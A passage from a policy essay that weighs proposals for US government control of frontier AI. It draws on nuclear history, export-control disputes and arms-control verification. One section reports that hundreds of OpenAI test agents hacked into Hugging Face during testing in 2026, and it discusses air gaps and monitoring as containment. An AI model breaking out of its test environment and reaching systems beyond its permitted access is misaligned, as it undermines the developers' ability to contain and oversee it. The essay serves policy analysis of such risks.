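He was just as troubled by the lack of any standard. In the opening of the post, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he calls the order a de facto licensing system and says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* had reported a week earlier that OpenAI had hired him, so he was criticizing a delay to his new employer's product. But he had also called the controls on Anthropic, a competitor, "simply cartoonish".

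People with very different politics share some of his concerns. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting models departed from the president's pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also describes the framework as voluntary in name only. Conner, who wrote that article too, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to set the terms and courts to review each decision.

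The episode is mixed evidence about state capacity. Officials moved extremely fast, imposing the export controls with "about 90 minutes' notice" by Ball's account in The Cognitive Revolution. But blocking a product takes only a letter, whereas Hammond's project would have to build data centres and run them well. His published risk tiers would give companies the clear rules that Ball found missing in June. The tiers could also cause much longer delays, because a company could not train its riskiest models until a government site was ready. A year's delay in construction would delay every model that needed the site by a year.

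### Testing dangerous models

Hammond's side has its own evidence from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI failed to contain models it was testing. The Harvard Crimson reported that in July hundreds of the company's test agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

A working air gap would have prevented the break-in, because a computer with no route to the internet cannot reach Hugging Face. But officials could set up the gap incorrectly, and even a correctly built one can fail when people carry files across it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which probably arrived on a USB drive, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz even though the site had no internet connection.

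An air gap also would not stop AI agents inside a sealed government building from attacking the machines around them. Preventing such attacks would take barriers between machines and close monitoring of the agents.

None of these precautions requires government ownership. A company can disconnect its own test site, and a regulator can require that and send inspectors. Hammond's better argument is that companies in a race have reasons to skimp on precautions, since isolation slows their engineers down. The incident fits that argument, although we can't tell from it whether officials would have been more careful. The June order would not have helped much, because its framework concerns models nearly ready for release and the break-in happened during testing.

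The case for government help is stronger when the threat comes from outside. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report in which the research organization RAND found that companies may need government help to stop determined foreign states from stealing model weights. That help could include intelligence about attackers and background checks on staff, neither of which requires government ownership.

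### Hammond's views in 2026

Hammond himself doesn't expect the government to take over the companies. Ufberg interviewed him in June 2026 for *What AI nationalization could really look like*, an article in the magazine Fast Company. Hammond considered an outright purchase implausible, partly because the leading companies had become so expensive and partly because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. His 2023 plan also left the companies with their owners, and his view of hard nationalization is close to Ball's and Thierer's.

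He thought soft nationalization was much more likely. The government can influence AI companies through purchasing rules, military contracts, export controls, security designations and pressure from the White House, all of which cost less than buying the companies. It used several of these on Anthropic in 2026. But these tools mostly restrain or pressure companies, and none would create the shared research programme that Hammond designed in 2023.

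Hammond also saw a plausible case for "nationalizing part of the upside" through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would share the gains from AI with the public. He reasoned that if AI automates much of the economy, a few investors could otherwise collect most of the gains. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a much more forceful version, a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies that would give the public voting shares and seats on their boards. Hammond did not endorse those terms.

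A fund without voting rights would avoid the kind of interference Thierer describes at U.S. Steel, but it would still give the government a financial interest in companies whose models it reviews. Officials who delayed a dangerous model would reduce the value of the public's shares, and they would have a reason to be harder on companies the fund had not invested in.

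## Would government control make international AI agreements easier?

Government control of AI would affect relations with both allies and rivals. Allies and foreign customers want assurance that American models will stay available and will not be used against their users. A rival such as China wants verification, meaning a way to check that the United States is keeping its side of an agreement. A degree of control that made a treaty with China easier could still drive away American companies' foreign customers.

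### The case for control

Only governments can sign treaties. If Washington promised Beijing that no American company would train a model above a certain size without giving notice, it would have to know about every such training run, show records to outsiders and stop anyone who broke the promise. A government that owned the data centres could do this by giving orders to its own staff, while one that regulates private companies would need a law, and the companies could challenge officials in court, as Anthropic did over its supply chain designation.

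State laboratories can also work directly with a rival's scientists. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, during visits that no private company could have arranged on its own. The measurements helped the two governments agree on how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of tests.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed a version of safety tiers, enforced by an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In his 2023 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond replied that the United States led in AI and should build such a framework at home first. As a precedent for his proposal, he traced the IAEA back to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which grew out of the Manhattan Project.

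Some nuclear policy specialists share his priorities. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. But a government can write domestic rules without owning data centres.

### What happened after 1946

The report is named after Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied much of its technical reasoning. Hammond is right that the report depended on people who had built the bomb and knew which steps were dangerous.

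However, they wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, rather than anything like the IAEA. They thought inspectors could never keep up with national programmes that were free to mine uranium and build their own plants. Their proposal went much further than putting the mines and plants under one government's control.

President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

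The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957. By then the American stockpile had grown from nine warheads in 1946 to more than 5,000.

The IAEA's job was also different from the one Baruch had in mind. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes IAEA inspections, which check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, from the verification of arms control treaties between states. Proposals for AI often mix the two. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires most of its members to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, but it exempts the five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China. Both have since volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA might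 therefore exempt the two countries that matter most.

In 1946 the American government had about as much control over the atomic bomb as a government can have over a new technology. It could negotiate on the project's behalf, disclose its work and commit it to limits, but it still failed to get an international agreement. That failure doesn't show that state control was the obstacle. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, and a privately owned American bomb would probably not have reassured him more. Governments that owned all their nuclear weapons later agreed to several treaties limiting them. Panda and McKeon conclude that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and changing who owns the technology does little to remove those.

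### Aschenbrenner's coalition

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much more ambitious case for government control in 2024. In "The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to look more like defence contracting or a public-private joint venture than a seizure of the companies. He thought that startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

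Aschenbrenner proposed that close allies help the United States build superintelligence. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their parts of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members industrial capacity. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. A wider group of countries, including some non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise that the United States would not use superintelligence to attack them. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on AI with military uses.

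The Quebec Agreement is an awkward model because it did not last. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. A government running a secret AI project could make promises quickly, but the next Congress or president could break them.

China appears in the essay mainly as a thief and a competitor. Another chapter in the same series, on the contest with authoritarian states, proposes a deal with Beijing, but only once it is clear America will win. China would get a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference. This resembles Baruch's offer, which also asked a rival to accept controls while America kept its lead. The Soviet Union chose to catch up instead, which took three years.

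### Trust abroad

Ball thinks government control would damage other countries' trust in American companies. TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of a March interview, reports him saying that other countries trust American companies more than Chinese ones because they see Chinese companies as state assets. In his view, treating American companies as arms of the military would end that advantage. The summary gets some other facts about the Anthropic dispute wrong.

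Ball also argued in his own Hyperdimensional essay that foreign governments cannot rely on American AI if they cannot predict what Washington will do to its AI companies. He expected the treatment of Anthropic to encourage middle-sized powers to develop their own models, an effort he considers mostly pointless. He also thought it would doom the American AI Exports Program, which he had worked on in the White House. He conceded that the best American models might become too good to refuse, but thought buyers would still see their dependence as a weakness to correct when they could.

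A test came in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how quickly competitors responded. The Chinese company Z.ai released a new model the next day and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

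Such a model takes more than two days to build, so the controls can only have affected the timing and marketing of its release. Chinese models were also gaining share before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the Chinese share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, at less than 2 percent in late 2024 and about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that Chinese models with downloadable weights had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that recent Chinese models offered many of the same abilities at much lower prices.

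These figures also complicate Ball's explanation. The Chinese state holds shares in leading AI companies and reviews models before their public release, but foreigners still use the models. Customers who download a model can run it on their own machines, where neither Beijing nor the developer can switch it off. Buyers seem to care at least as much about who can cut them off as about who owns the supplier. Ball's argument is stronger for models that the supplier runs on its own servers, because customers have to send their data there.

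Hammond's safety project would leave commercial products in private hands, so it might worry foreign customers less than a sudden export ban did. But the most powerful models would be harder to sell, because their developers would have trained them in government buildings under official supervision, and a foreign ministry might reasonably see them as state products.

Ball's argument is mainly about exports and alliances. China's decision to sign a treaty would not depend on whether it trusted Anthropic as a supplier. But foreign trust could affect a treaty indirectly. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services. If distrust of America leads more of them to train powerful models, more governments will have to join before either side feels safe.

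### How China would see a government project

Another objection is that China would have reasons to stop such a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) examines the 2024 congressional commission's proposal for a race to AGI. It describes a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese citizens. If the project succeeded, America could dominate everyone else, and if its managers lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.

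Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to respond to a US Manhattan Project for AI with sabotage. It could begin by spying and quietly corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Burying the data centres to protect them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat could also help diplomacy, because a country that fears sabotage has a reason to accept inspections that show its data centres are harmless.

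This prediction depends on China knowing which project to attack and accepting the risk of war. It also applies to private projects. A company close to superintelligence should frighten Beijing too, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that large corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". State control would mainly remove doubt about who would command the resulting AI.

Hammond wanted his project to study dangerous models rather than win a race, but China could not tell that from satellite images. His plan to train models larger than any company could afford would make the project's purpose even harder to judge. Publishing its aims would help only if China could verify them.

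An article in the Cairo Review warned that the American and Chinese governments already interpret each other's soft nationalization as militarization. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that the US government would not let a private company's values limit its use of AI. American analysts often describe Chinese companies as effectively nationalized. The article predicted that planned talks between the two countries would produce modest results at best, such as ways of reporting incidents to each other.

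Talk of a new Manhattan Project feeds these suspicions. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and notes that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument for a government chain of command, since the nuclear chain of command also ends with a single person.

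Gibbons also points out that the harm from a released model comes later, when people misuse it. A treaty can limit warheads by counting them, but a limit on AI may also have to cover who gets access to a finished model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history, is more favourable to the comparison and concludes that it can inform policy despite such differences.

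Merging the companies' work could also change the pace of the race. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, a single Western project could pool everyone's chips and gain a larger lead over China than several could, which would give America time to slow down when the models became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

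Forethought considers the overall effect on the race unclear, but its best guess is that the race would intensify. Even a larger American lead could make a treaty less likely. Daley thinks a leader that expects its advantage to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring. A merger might therefore make America less interested in negotiating, even while giving it more time to do so.

### Inspecting private companies

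The case for government control is weaker if inspectors can check private companies just as well, as they already do in the chemical industry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, governments declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, including many that are privately owned. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then visit some of them, about 240 in a typical year before the pandemic.

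Each member country passes a law that requires its companies to cooperate. In the United States, a company can refuse to let the inspectors in, but officials can ask a judge for a warrant. American chemical manufacturers supported the treaty and helped work out how inspections could protect their trade secrets, but Congress insisted on limits, including a ban on sending samples to laboratories abroad.

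The IAEA also inspects privately owned reactors. Japan's Kansai Electric, for example, runs nuclear power stations under an agreement between the agency and the Japanese government. Inspectors check the company's fuel records, count fuel assemblies and install cameras and seals.

Private ownership did not prevent arms control between the superpowers either. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, Soviet inspectors kept watch outside a plant in Utah where the company Hercules had made rocket motors, and American inspectors did the same at a Soviet missile factory. Both countries' inspectors stayed until 2001.

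Daley outlines a similar arrangement for AI. The United States and China would have to declare, and allow monitoring of, any training run above an agreed amount of computation. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large data centres to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The companies could stay private. A law would also give the arrangement a firmer basis than the improvised orders Washington used in 2026.

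NIPP (2026), a publication from a national security think tank, objects that China would sign such a treaty and cheat, while the rule of law would force Americans to obey it. History gives this fear some support. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined a ban on biological weapons that had no inspections, then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. But if NIPP is right, the larger obstacle to a reliable agreement would be the Chinese state's control over its own companies, not private ownership in America. Nationalizing American companies would not reduce that control.

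AI would still be much harder to inspect than plutonium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know something is wrong if that much is missing. But a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Chips are easier to count, but inspectors also need to know what the chips were used for, because the same data centre can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

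Checking whether a country is complying with an AI agreement could expose the secrets it most wants to keep. Daley compares the problem to the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. More inspections would have made cheating easier to detect but also given spies more opportunities. The governments settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance.

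Chips that produce a cryptographic record of their use might reduce this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a facility's code and report only whether it complied. The inspected country would have to trust the AI to keep everything else secret, and its rival would have to trust that the report was accurate.

Government ownership could make these inspections harder. A few large state facilities would be easy to find and watch from outside, but Hammond wanted the ones with the most dangerous models to be top secret, and governments usually guard such places more closely than commercial data centres. The air gap he proposed would also stop chips from reporting over the internet, so China would have to rely on a specially built one-way connection or send inspectors inside.
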